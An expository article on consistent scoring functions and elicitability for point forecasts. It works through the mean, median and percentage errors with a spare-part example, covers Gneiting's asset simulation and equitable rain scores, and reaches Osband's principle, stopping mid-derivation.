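# Consistent scoring functions for comparing point forecasts

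## What is being compared when two point forecasts are scored?

A point forecast is a forecast that consists of a single number, such as 21 degrees for tomorrow's maximum temperature or 2.1% for next year's inflation. A scoring function assigns a penalty to each forecast by comparing it with the value that later occurs, called the outcome. An evaluator averages each forecaster's penalties over many cases and ranks the forecasters, lowest average first. Companies, weather services and the organisers of forecasting competitions all do this, but they use different scoring functions, and two scoring functions can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders. The theory of consistent scoring functions describes the conditions under which such a ranking is meaningful.

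A forecaster usually thinks that more than one value is possible. The possible values and their probabilities make up the predictive distribution. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) holds that forecasts should give the full distribution, but accepts that decisions, markets, reporting requirements and tradition often call for one number. A rule for reducing the distribution to one number is called a functional.

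### Four functionals of one distribution

A warehouse stocks a slow-moving spare part. In any month it sells none with probability 0.75 and ten with probability 0.25. Here are four functionals of that distribution.

- The **mean** is the probability-weighted average of the possible values: 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.
- The **median** is the value that splits the probability in half, with at least half of it at or below the value and at least half at or above. Here it is 0, because zero sales alone have probability 0.75.
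- A **quantile** is the value that the outcome stays at or below with a stated probability, and the median is the 0.5-quantile. The 0.9-quantile here is 10, since sales stay at or below any smaller non-negative number with probability only 0.75. A quantile need not be unique: every number from 0 to 10 is a 0.75-quantile of this distribution.
- An **expectile** is the minimiser of expected squared error when errors above and below carry different weights. If outcomes above the forecast carry weight 0.9 and outcomes below it 0.1, the expectile is the number $x$ that solves 0.9 × 0.25 × (10 − $x$) = 0.1 × 0.75 × $x$, which is 7.5. Equal weights give the mean again.

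A forecaster who knows the distribution exactly could answer "how many will we sell next month?" with 2.5, 0, 10 or 7.5. Which number is useful depends on the user. The mean is right for a yearly budget, because twelve times 2.5 gives the expected annual sales of 30. A manager who wants to fill every order in at least nine months out of ten needs ten parts on the shelf.

### Four common error measures

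The scoring function $S(x, y)$ compares the forecast $x$ with the outcome $y$, and lower scores are better. Four choices of $S$ are especially common. The last two columns of the table give the scores for forecasts of half and double the outcome.

| Measure | $S(x, y)$ | Forecast 5, outcome 10 | Forecast 10, outcome 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | $(x-y)^2$ | 25 | 25 |
| Absolute error | $\lvert x-y\rvert$ | 5 | 5 |
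| Absolute percentage error | $\lvert (x-y)/y\rvert$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Relative error | $\lvert (x-y)/x\rvert$ | 1 | 0.5 |

Squared and absolute error depend only on the size of the miss. The other two apply to strictly positive quantities, and they treat high and low forecasts differently. A positive forecast below the outcome has an absolute percentage error under 1 however bad it is, while a forecast above the outcome can have an error of any size. With relative error it is the other way round. (The name is not standard. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, use "relative error" for a forecast's error divided by the error of a benchmark forecast.)

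Given $n$ forecasts $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and their outcomes $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, the average score is

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x_i, y_i).$$

MSE, MAE and MAPE are this average under squared, absolute and absolute percentage error. RMSE is the square root of MSE, so it ranks forecasts the same way.

An average score summarizes past cases, while the expected score is the mean of $S(x, Y)$ when the outcome $Y$ follows its true distribution. The average converges to the expected score as the number of independent cases of the same kind grows, but the two can be far apart in a short run. If the warehouse's months are independent, it sells nothing for four months in a row with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. In that case, a forecaster who said 0 each time has an average squared error of 0, and one who said 2.5 has an average of 6.25, even though 2.5 has the lower expected squared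 error.

### How the ranking reverses

Suppose two forecasters both know the true distribution of the warehouse's sales. One reports the mean and the other the median.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 (the mean) | 0.75 × 2.5² + 0.25 × 7.5² = 18.75 | 0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 7.5 = 3.75 |
| 0 (the median) | 0.75 × 0² + 0.25 × 10² = 25 | 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 |

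Under squared error the first forecaster wins, and under absolute error the second. For a general forecast $x$ between 0 and 10, the expected squared error is $18.75 + (x-2.5)^2$, which is smallest at the mean. The expected absolute error is $2.5 + 0.5x$, which is smallest at 0 because raising the forecast by one unit adds one unit of error in three months out of four and removes one unit in the other. Since the two forecasters have the same information and beliefs, each ranking compares the functionals they report rather than their skill.

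Percentage error would not settle which forecast is better, because it requires dividing by zero in every month without sales. Hyndman and Koehler objected to several measures from the M-competition and the M3-competition, two large public contests between forecasting methods, because the measures give infinite or undefined values in common situations.

A mismatch can also put an ignorant forecaster ahead of an expert. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value. Each value is the square of a mean-zero normal variable whose variance changes from day to day. A "statistician" knows each day's variance and forecasts the true mean. An "optimist" forecasts 5 every day and a "pessimist" 0.05, although the long-run mean of the process is 1. The last row of the table shows the statistician's results after learning the scoring function beforehand and issuing the optimal point forecast,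 the one with the lowest expected score.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistician, reporting the mean | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician, told the measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

When the statistician reports the mean, they come first only under squared error. The pessimist wins under absolute percentage error and, barely, under absolute error, and the optimist wins under relative error. If the statistician is told which measure will be used, they come first or equal first under every measure without knowing anything more about the asset, but their forecasts change a great deal. For absolute error they report the median, about 0.455 times the day's variance, and for relative error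 they report about 2.366 times the variance. For absolute percentage error the expected score keeps falling as the forecast shrinks towards zero, so they report 0.0000000001 every day. That forecast has by far the best score under this measure, but it is useless for predicting what the asset will be worth.

### The missing directive

In 1985, Murphy and Daan assumed that forecasters receive a "directive", such as an instruction to forecast the expected value. Mean squared error is then an appropriate measure, because forecasting the mean minimises it. They called measures that correspond to a directive in this way "consistent", which is the origin of the term.

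Many forecasters never get a directive. Engelberg, Manski and Williams observed in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (2009) that people who collect forecasts often ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best". Some respondents may report their mean, others their median or their mode (the most probable value). Others may report a quantile because overpredicting is worse for them than underpredicting, or the reverse.

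The US Survey of Professional Forecasters provided data to check this, because it collects each respondent's point predictions of growth and inflation along with their probability distribution for each. Most point predictions lay close to the centre of the respondent's own distribution. The rest tended to be more optimistic about the economy than the respondent's mean, median or mode. The ambiguity therefore made little difference to the number most of these forecasters gave, but the larger deviations tended to go in the same direction, so averaging would not cancel them out.

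The European Central Bank does not tell participants in its own survey which measure to report as their point forecast. When it asked about their methods in 2023, 46% said they reported the mean of their distribution, 23% the mode and 20% the median (ECB, 2024). In 2008, 75% had reported the mean. An evaluator who ranks these institutions by squared error therefore judges roughly four in ten of them on the mean, which they did not set out to report. This does no harm if their distributions are symmetric with a single peak, because the mean, median and mode then coincide, but it does when they see inflation risks as lopsided.

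### Which measures people use

Gneiting counted the measures of forecasting performance used in the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology. His counts add up to 208 articles that summarised performance by an average score. Of these, 177 used squared error, 51 used absolute error and 17 used absolute percentage error, and some used more than one.

Firms had different habits, according to four surveys of businesses and organisations that Gneiting also collected. In the oldest, from 1982, squared error was the most common measure, at 27% of respondents, ahead of absolute error at 19% and absolute percentage error at 9%. In the surveys of 1995, 2006 and 2007, absolute percentage error was the most common, at between 44% and 52%, and squared error had fallen to 10% or less. Gneiting guesses that percentage errors are popular because businesses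 mostly forecast demand, sales and costs, which are never negative.

Those figures are old, but forecasters still measure their own accuracy in much the same ways. Goodwin, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Business forecasting methods*, surveyed 370 managers in 2020 and 2021. Among organisations that used statistical or machine-learning methods at least sometimes, more than 90% said they monitored forecast accuracy. For machine learning, *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (2026) lists MAE, RMSE and MAPE as the most common measures for point forecasts. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) found that epidemic modellers preferred MAE and RMSE for the number of new cases and the height of a peak, and MAE for the timing of the peak.

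The M4 competition, a successor to M3, used two measures (Cerqueira et al., 2025, *ModelRadar*). One expresses the absolute error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the outcome. The other is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which divides the mean absolute error by that of a naive forecast repeating the value from one season earlier. Hyndman and Koehler had proposed scaled errors as the standard measure. Scaling makes errors comparable across series of different sizes, but it doesn't change the functional being forecast, so the optimal forecast under MASE is still the median (*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, 2022).

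Researchers disagree about how often the choice changes the result in practice. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* cites a study by Tabataba and colleagues in which each error measure gave a different ranking of epidemic models. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021), a large empirical comparison, found only small discrepancies between measures, especially within one family such as percentage or scaled errors. Cerqueira et al. write that most measures give the same best model once the sample is large enough.

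A large sample cannot fully explain the agreement. In the warehouse example, a longer record only makes the reversal more certain, because the averages settle at 18.75 against 25 under one measure and at 3.75 against 2.5 under the other. The shape of the distribution matters more. The mean and median differ when the distribution is skewed. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* gives intermittent series as the example, and the spare part is a simple case. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* adds that the optimal forecast under MAPE differs from both the mean and the median. The large comparison also used accuracy ranks averaged across forecasts, which can agree between measures even when the ranking reverses for one skewed quantity.

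### Naming the target in advance

An evaluator can remove the ambiguity by announcing the scoring function or by naming the functional, which *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) describes as implicit and explicit guidance, respectively. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered forecasts from many teams, chose absolute error, so *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) concluded that teams should submit their median. The paper also argued against mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur gives the same percentage error as forecasting 2 when 4 occur, although the first miss is much more serious.

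If the evaluator starts from the functional instead, the scoring function must meet two conditions. It must be consistent for the functional, meaning that the functional's true value has the lowest expected score. It must also be order sensitive, meaning that when two forecasts err in the same direction, the one nearer the true value does not have the higher expected score. In the spare part example, squared error meets both conditions for the mean, because its expected score for a forecast $x$, $18.75 + (x-2.5)^2$, is lowest at the true mean of 2.5 and rises on either side. Absolute error fails the first condition, since a forecast of 0 has a lower expected score than the true mean.

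## Why must the true value have the lowest expected loss?

An evaluator who asks for the warehouse's mean monthly sales but scores the answers by absolute error will come to prefer a forecast of 0 to the true mean, and a longer record makes this more certain. The expected score must be lowest at the true value of the functional to prevent this. Nobody knows the true distribution in advance, so this requirement must hold for every distribution that might be the true one.

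### The definition

Let $T$ be a functional and $\mathcal{F}$ a class of distributions. Gneiting calls a scoring function $S$ consistent for $T$, relative to this class, when

$$\mathbb{E}_F\,S(x,Y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_F\,S(t,Y)$$

for every distribution $F$ in the class, every true value $t$ of the functional under $F$, and every forecast $x$. The subscript means that the outcome $Y$ follows $F$. The scoring function is strictly consistent if only true values reach the minimum. (There can be more than one true value, as with the 0.75-quantile of spare-part sales.)

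Without strictness, the definition is easy to satisfy. A scoring function that gives every forecast a score of 0 is consistent for every functional but useless for comparing forecasts.

Whether a scoring function is consistent also depends on the class of distributions. If every distribution in the class is symmetric with a finite mean, absolute error is consistent for the mean, because the mean is then also a median. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean if the distributions have finite variance. If the variance is infinite, every forecast has an infinite expected squared error, so the true mean has the same expected loss as any other forecast.

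### Why squared error gives the mean and absolute error the median

Write $\mu$ for the mean of $Y$ and split the error into two parts, $x - Y = (x-\mu) + (\mu - Y)$. Squaring this produces a cross term, $2(x-\mu)(\mu-Y)$, whose expectation is zero because $Y$ is on average equal to $\mu$. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}(x-Y)^2 = (x-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The forecaster has no influence on the variance, and the other term is zero only at $x = \mu$.

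For absolute error, let $m$ be a median and consider a higher forecast $x$. If the outcome is at or below $m$, moving from $m$ to $x$ increases the error by exactly $x-m$. If the outcome is above $m$, the move reduces the error by at most $x-m$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}|x-Y| - \mathbb{E}|m-Y| \;\ge\; (x-m)\,[P(Y\le m) - P(Y>m)] \;\ge\; 0,$$

where the last step holds because at least half the probability lies at or below a median. The same argument works for forecasts below $m$, and only another median can tie.

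The absolute-error argument depends on the probability on each side of the forecast but not on how far away the outcomes are. If the warehouse sold a thousand parts instead of ten in its busy months, the mean would rise from 2.5 to 250, but the median would still be 0.

### Every score has a target

Both derivations start from a scoring function and find the forecast that minimises its expected score. Gneiting proves a general theorem that a scoring function is consistent for a functional exactly when, under every distribution in the class, the functional's values are optimal point forecasts. The proof takes one line because both conditions are the same inequality, but Gneiting remarks that the result is not widely appreciated.

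An evaluator who picks an error measure also picks a functional, whether or not they know which one. They can find it by working out which forecast minimizes the expected error under that measure.

Multiplying a scoring function by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, does not change which forecast has the lowest expected score.

### The reversals in Gneiting's simulation

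The duality explains why the winner of the asset-value simulation changed with the error measure. The variance of the underlying normal variable is 0.05 plus three quarters of the previous day's variance plus a fifth of the previous day's asset value. It jumps after a large asset value and then decays, so volatile days cluster. The statistician reports the day's variance, which is also the mean of the asset value, while the optimist always reports 5 and the pessimist 0.05. Ziegel (2025) reran the simulation in *Point predictions and elicitability* and got the same winners.

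| Forecaster (Ziegel's run) | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistician, reporting the mean | 3.75 | 0.95 | 19,796 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 20.66 | 4.31 | 93,820 | 0.86 |
| Pessimist | 5.31 | 0.94 | 939 | 18.77 |
| Statistician, told the measure | 3.75 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Under **absolute error**, the pessimist beats the statistician by 0.01 in both runs (0.96 against 0.97 in Gneiting's). The asset value has a long upper tail, so it falls below its mean on about 68% of days. The statistician's forecast is therefore well above the median, and its expected absolute error is about 0.97 times the day's variance. A forecast of zero would have an expected error equal to the variance, and the pessimist's forecast of 0.05 does slightly better. Reporting the mean therefore loses nearly all of the statistician's advantage.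 Reporting the median, which is 0.455 times the variance, lowers the expected error to 0.86 times the variance.

**Relative error** divides the absolute error by the forecast. If someone always gives the same number, their average relative error is their average absolute error divided by that number. The optimist wins because of the larger divisor, since 4.31 divided by 5 is 0.86, while the pessimist's 0.94 divided by 0.05 is almost 19.

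**Absolute percentage error** divides by the outcome, which is often very close to zero here. When $y$ is tiny, $|(x-y)/y|$ is roughly $x/y$, so the average score is nearly proportional to the forecast. In both runs, the optimist's forecast and score are each 100 times the pessimist's. The expectation of $1/Y$ is infinite in this model, so every positive forecast has an infinite expected score and, strictly speaking, no optimal forecast exists. The averages depend on the few smallest outcomes in each run, which is why Ziegel's are 13 to 15 times smaller than Gneiting's. Forecasting almost zero every day still gives an average close to 1 in any run of ordinary length.

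### What happens when the score is weighted by the outcome

Absolute percentage error is absolute error multiplied by $1/y$. Unlike multiplication by a constant, this changes the optimal forecast, and Gneiting proved how. Let $w(y)$ be a non-negative weight and $f$ the density of $Y$. The expected weighted score is

$$\mathbb{E}[w(Y)\,S(x,Y)] = \int S(x,y)\,w(y)f(y)\,dy = c\int S(x,y)\,f_w(y)\,dy,$$

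where $c = \int w(y)f(y)\,dy$ must be finite and positive, and $f_w(y) = w(y)f(y)/c$ is again a density. Apart from the constant $c$, the right-hand side is the ordinary expected score for a different distribution. So if $S$ is consistent for a functional, the weighted score is consistent for that functional applied to the reweighted distribution. Weighted squared error no longer gives the mean of $Y$ but the mean of a variable with density $f_w$.

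For absolute percentage error, the optimal forecast is the median of the distribution you get by multiplying the probability of each outcome $y$ by $1/y$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. This shifts weight from large outcomes to small ones, which lowers the forecast. *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)* (2011) uses dice to warn against the measure, and the effect appears even with a single fair die.

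| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True probability | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Probability after weighting by $1/y$ | 0.408 | 0.204 | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.082 | 0.068 |

The median of the die is any number from 3 to 4. After weighting, outcomes 1 and 2 have a combined probability of 0.61, so the median is 2. A forecast of 2 has an expected percentage error of 52%, compared with 71% for the mean of 3.5, even though four of the six faces are above 2. Squaring the percentage error lowers the optimal forecast further, to about 1.64.

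*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives a continuous example that looks more like sales data, a gamma distribution with density $ye^{-y}$. Its mean is 2 and its median is 1.678. Dividing the density by $y$ leaves $e^{-y}$, whose median, $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, is the forecast that minimises expected percentage error. This forecast is about a third of the mean, and the outcome exceeds it roughly 85% of the time.

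Tofallis writes in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* that a company that picks its forecasting method by MAPE will systematically favor methods whose predictions are too low, and that few practitioners know this. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* describes papers in leading machine-learning venues that also misuse MAPE, applying it to series for which it is clearly inadequate because the researchers take it for a generic time-series error measure.

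Tofallis examines the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome as a replacement. This avoids dividing by small outcomes, but the new measure also favors a particular summary of the distribution. The optimal forecast is the geometric mean (about 1.53 in the gamma example) if the evaluator squares the logarithm, and the ordinary median if the evaluator takes its absolute value. Neither version is suitable for a company that needs the mean for its budget.

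The weighting theorem also covers relative error, although the forecast is in the denominator there, because

$$\left|\frac{x-y}{x}\right| = y\left|\frac{1}{x}-\frac{1}{y}\right|.$$

The distance between reciprocals is consistent for the median, just like absolute error, and the factor $y$ shifts weight towards large outcomes. This is why the informed forecaster in the asset simulation multiplies the variance by 2.366. Patton had earlier estimated such factors numerically, getting 3.10 for one heavy-tailed variant of the model, where the theorem gives 3.40.

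### A forecaster who wins by being wrong

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) gives a cleaner example of a mismatch, using simulated failure times for 10,000 products. Each failure time is the sum of three independent random parts, measured in months. The forecasters "HighInfoHannah" and "PessimisticPenny" both know the first two parts exactly. The third follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one month. Hannah knows this, but Penny wrongly believes the mean is half a month.

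| What the forecasters report | Measure | Hannah | Penny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | Squared error | 0.987 | 1.229 |
| Mean | Absolute error | 0.729 | 0.706 |
| Median | Absolute error | 0.686 | 0.754 |

If the evaluator asks for means but scores them by absolute error, Penny does better than Hannah. Hannah adds the true mean of the unknown part, 1 month, to the part they both know, and Penny adds 0.5 months. The best amount to add under absolute error is the true median of the unknown part, $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ months, and Penny's wrong mean happens to be closer to it. If both report medians instead, Hannah adds the true median and Penny adds only 0.35 months, so Hannah does better.

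All the differences in this table are statistically significant, but a significance test can show only that Penny's average score really is lower, not that the score suits the forecast.

Taggart and colleagues also scored only the products that had failed within four months, about 21% of them. This time the forecasters submitted whole distributions, and the evaluator used a measure under which the true distribution normally has the lowest expected score. Penny won again, with a lower score of 0.237 against 0.315. Dropping the late failures gives them a weight of zero, so the measure favours forecasts made as if every product failed early. Selecting cases for their extreme outcomes distorts a ranking for the same reason.

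### Rain forecasts that depend on the usual weather

Meteorologists have long used "equitable" scores, which are meant to keep anyone from gaining by always forecasting the same thing. When outcomes follow the climatology, the long-run distribution of weather at a place, these scores give every constant forecast the same expected score. One such score, SEEPS, is now common in tests of rainfall forecasts from both physics-based and machine-learning models. It sorts rainfall into dry, light and heavy, and sets the boundary between light and heavy separately for each place.

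Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, found that the optimal forecasts for a broad class of these scores are "crossing points". A crossing point is a rainfall amount at which the forecaster's probability of that much rain or less goes from below the climatological probability to above it.

Equitable scores can make strange forecasts optimal. In their example, a weather system passes over nine places, and at each the forecaster sees a 65% chance of rain, with a mean of 2.9 mm and a median of 2.5 mm. The places differ only in climate, from rain on 10% of days in the driest to 90% in the wettest. Under one equitable score for single-number forecasts, the optimal forecast is 11.6 mm in the driest place and 0 mm in the wettest, even though the forecaster sees only a 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm at each place.

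SEEPS behaves similarly. Suppose the forecaster gives dry weather a probability of 40%, light rain 50% and heavy rain 10%. The optimal forecast is "dry" where 30% of days are dry, "light" where 50% are, and "heavy" where 80% are. Where 80% of days are dry, the forecaster's 10% for heavy rain is above the usual 7% or so, and SEEPS heavily penalises missing a rare category.

A crossing point is a legitimate target for someone who wants to know how today differs from normal. But a user who reads the forecast as an amount of rain needs to know the local climatology to interpret it. Taggart and Loveday conclude that SEEPS in effect favours models that produce too much rain in dry climates and too little in wet ones.

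Defenders of equitable scores argue that these scores discourage bias and make the spread of forecasts resemble the spread of observations. Taggart and Loveday tested the second claim in a simple model with normal distributions. Forecasts of the mean varied less than the observations, and crossing points varied more. For single-number forecasts, the spread of the mean forecasts was closer to the observed spread at both levels of uncertainty they tried.

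Another measure popular in environmental science, Willmott's index of agreement, has an even less intuitive target. The index isn't an average of separate scores, so the definition of consistency doesn't apply directly. However, Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025) proved in *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* that two constant forecasts give the best value of the index, the mean plus one standard deviation and the mean minus one standard deviation. For a long record of spare-part sales these are about 6.8 and −1.8, and always forecasting the mean gives the worst possible value.

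### Honest reports and fair rankings

There are two reasons to insist on consistency, and they apply to different situations. The first is incentives. A forecaster who knows the scoring function and wants a low score will report the number that minimizes the expected score under their own predictive distribution. If the evaluator asks for the mean and the score is consistent for the mean, the forecaster can achieve this by reporting the mean of that distribution, as asked.

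Taggart and Loveday point out that meteorologists traditionally define hedging as issuing a forecast that differs from one's judgement. By that definition, any single number is a hedge unless the forecaster is certain. A point forecaster can therefore be honest only in a narrower sense, by reporting a specified functional of their predictive distribution, such as its mean or median.

The incentive also depends on what the forecaster wants. In a contest between two forecasters to predict a single month of spare-part sales, the one with the lower squared error might win the whole prize. If one reports the mean of 2.5, the other can report 2.4 and win whenever nothing sells, which has probability 0.75. The expected squared error of 2.4 is slightly higher, but the prize depends only on whose forecast is closer that month.

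The other reason concerns evaluation, and it applies even if the forecaster is a computer program with no stake in the result. Here the expected score is calculated under the true distribution. Under a consistent score, a forecaster who has extra information and reports the right functional of the resulting distribution can't have a higher expected score than someone with less information, because they could have reported the same number as that person. The failure-time simulation shows this for squared error. A forecaster who knew none of the three parts scored 6.189, one who knew the first part scored 3.066, and Hannah, who knew two, scored 0.987.

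For statistical models, the training loss serves as the instruction. Tyralis and Papacharalampous explain that a model trained on absolute error learns to predict medians, while one trained on squared error learns to predict means. If the outcomes are skewed, each model scores better than the other on the loss it was trained on, so comparing them on a single measure may mostly show which loss each modeller chose.

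### One submission, several measures

Many forecasting competitions accept one number per case and score it in several ways. If the measures have different targets, no submission can be optimal under all of them. In the warehouse example, 2.5 is optimal under squared error and 0 under absolute error, while any number in between is optimal under neither.

Adding the measures together does not solve the problem, because the sum is itself a scoring function with its own optimal forecast. For squared plus absolute error, that forecast is 2.25 parts, but it depends on the unit in which sales are counted. If the organiser counts in boxes of ten instead, squared errors shrink by a factor of 100 and absolute errors by only 10, so the optimal forecast falls to 0.

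The M4 competition used a weighted average of scaled and percentage errors, two measures that generally have different optimal forecasts. In *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on M4, Kolassa argued that a forecaster should usually derive a different point forecast for each measure.

Organisers sometimes also require forecasts for individual products to sum to the forecast for the total. Means always meet this requirement, but forecasts that minimise percentage error do not. For two independent products with the gamma distribution above, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* gives optimal forecasts of 0.693 each but 2.674 for their total.

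*Forecasting and loss functions* argues that fitting a model with the same loss used to judge it is impractical, because any forecast has many uses, and that there is little evidence that doing so would change the results of competitions. Matching the losses may well make little difference for roughly symmetric series, where the targets nearly coincide, but Penny's win shows that it can matter for skewed quantities. Any forecast does have many uses, but that seems a better reason to collect several numbers than to ignore which one was collected.

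If a competition uses measures with different targets, Gneiting recommends allowing contestants to enter a separate forecast for each measure. Using several measures does no harm when all of them are consistent for the same functional, because the same forecast is then optimal under each measure and under any sum of them, whatever their units.

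## For which quantities does such a scoring function exist?

A functional is elicitable if at least one scoring function is strictly consistent for it. Osband studied this property in a 1985 doctoral thesis, and Lambert, Pennock and Shoham named it in 2008. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median, so both are elicitable. If a functional is not elicitable, then for every scoring function there is some distribution under which a wrong forecast has an expected score at least as low as that of the true value.

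Like consistency, elicitability depends on the class of distributions. A functional is more likely to be elicitable on a smaller class, because the scoring function has to work for fewer distributions. If it is not elicitable on a small class, it is not elicitable on any larger class that contains it. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) therefore looks for failures of elicitability among distributions with only two possible outcomes, where the arithmetic is easy.

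### A test based on mixtures

To draw from a mixture of two distributions $F_0$ and $F_1$, pick $F_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $F_0$ otherwise, then draw the outcome from the one you picked. The expected score of a forecast $x$ under the mixture $F_\lambda$ is a weighted average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{F_\lambda} S(x,Y) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{F_0} S(x,Y) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{F_1} S(x,Y).$$

Suppose $S$ is strictly consistent and the functional has the same value $t$ under $F_0$ and $F_1$. The expected score under a mixture of $F_0$ and $F_1$ is a weighted average of the expected scores under each. Since $t$ minimises both expected scores, it also minimises their weighted average. By strict consistency, $t$ is therefore also a value of the functional under the mixture.

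A level set of a functional consists of all distributions in the class for which the functional has the same value. Osband showed that an elicitable functional has convex level sets, meaning that any mixture of distributions in a level set is also in that set if the mixture belongs to the class. The median has this property even though it is not an average. If two distributions each have half their probability on either side of 3, so does any mixture of them.

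The variance fails. An outcome that is certain to be 0 has variance 0, and so does an outcome that is certain to be 1. An equal mixture of the two is a coin toss between 0 and 1, with variance 0.25. If a score were strictly consistent for the variance, a forecast of 0 would have to beat a forecast of 0.25 in both certain cases:

$$S(0,0) < S(0.25,0) \quad\text{and}\quad S(0,1) < S(0.25,1).$$

Averaging the two inequalities shows that 0 also beats 0.25 for the coin toss, where 0.25 is the right answer.

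The failure also occurs when the outcomes are uncertain. In *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, Brehmer (2017) calculates the variance of a general mixture. If two distributions have the same variance $v$ and means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, mixing them with positive weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ gives a variance of $v + \lambda(1-\lambda)(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2$, which is larger than $v$ whenever the means differ.

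The variance has no strictly consistent scoring function even when the class is restricted to normal distributions. A normal distribution with variance 2 is a mixture of normal distributions with variance 1, whose means are spread around its centre. A strictly consistent score would have to give the forecast 1 a better expected score than the forecast 2 under every component, and therefore under the mixture, where the correct forecast is 2.

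The square of the mean also fails the same test. It is 1 for a distribution with mean 1 and for one with mean −1, but 0 for their equal mixture. Gneiting notes that the sum of two different quantiles generally fails, and so does Expected Shortfall, the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases.

### Getting the variance back

Forecasters can still be scored on the variance if they also report the mean. This follows from Osband's revelation principle, which states that a one-to-one transformation $g$ of an elicitable functional $T$ is elicitable. If $S(x,y)$ is strictly consistent for $T$, then $S(g^{-1}(x),y)$ is strictly consistent for $g(T)$, because the evaluator can undo the transformation before scoring. The mean and variance together are a one-to-one transformation of the mean and second moment, which are jointly elicitable. The square of the mean is not elicitable in general, because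 means of 1 and −1 have the same square. If all outcomes are positive, squaring is one-to-one on the possible means, so the square of the mean is elicitable.

The second moment, $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$, is the mean of the variable $Y^2$, so squared error elicits it when applied to $y^2$. The mean and the second moment together determine the variance, and the mean and the variance together determine the second moment, which is $v + m^2$. Substituting this into the sum of two squared errors gives a score for a reported mean $m$ and variance $v$:

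$$S(m,v,y) = (m-y)^2 + (v+m^2-y^2)^2.$$

This score is strictly consistent for the pair if fourth moments are finite. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) constructs a different score for the pair that requires only finite second moments.

The score evaluates the reported mean and variance together, and an error in one changes the best value of the other. Monthly spare-part sales have mean 2.5, variance 18.75 and second moment 25. If a forecaster reports a mean of 2, the expected score is lowest for a reported variance of 25 − 2² = 21, so reporting the true variance of 18.75 gives a worse result. The score can therefore rank forecasters on their variances alone only if they all report the correct mean.

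Brehmer points out that if the mean is known to be zero, the variance equals the second moment and is elicitable by itself. The normal variable Gneiting uses to simulate an asset value is an example.

The same method works for skewness and kurtosis, which measure a distribution's asymmetry and the weight of its tails. Neither is elicitable alone, but each is elicitable jointly with the necessary moments. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) uses "elicitation complexity" for the number of elicitable components needed to recover a quantity. The variance has an elicitation complexity of at most two.

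### Osband's principle

An identification function helps in finding all the scores that are consistent for an elicitable functional. It is a function $V(x,y)$ whose expectation is zero exactly when $x$ is the true value of the functional. For the mean, $V(x,y) = x-y$ works, since its expectation is $x-\mu$.

For the $\alpha$-quantile, the usual identification function is $\mathbb{1}(x\ge y)-\alpha$, where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Its expectation is the probability of an outcome at or below $x$, minus $\alpha$. If the distribution has no jumps, this expectation is zero at the $\alpha$-quantile. For spare-part sales, the probability jumps from 0.75 to 1 at ten parts, so the expectation is never zero for $\alpha=0.9$.

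Osband's principle connects identification functions to scores, and Gneiting explains it with two-point distributions. We write $S'(x,y)$ for the derivative of the score with respect to the forecast.

1. Take a forecast $x$, an outcome $a$ below it and an outcome $b$ above it. Choose the probability $p$ of $a$ so that $x$ is the true value of the functional, which means that $p\,V(x,a) + (1-p)\,V(x,b) = 0$. For the mean, with $x=2.5$, $a=0$ and $b=10$, this gives $p=0.75$, the spare-part distribution.
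2. If the score is consistent, its expectation under this distribution is lowest at $x$. If it is also smooth, the derivative is zero there, so $p\,S'(x,a) + (1-p)\,S'(x,b) = 0$.
3. The two equations use the same probabilities. Combining them gives
$$\frac{S'(x,a)}{V(x,a)} = \frac{S'(x,b)}{V(x,b)}.$$
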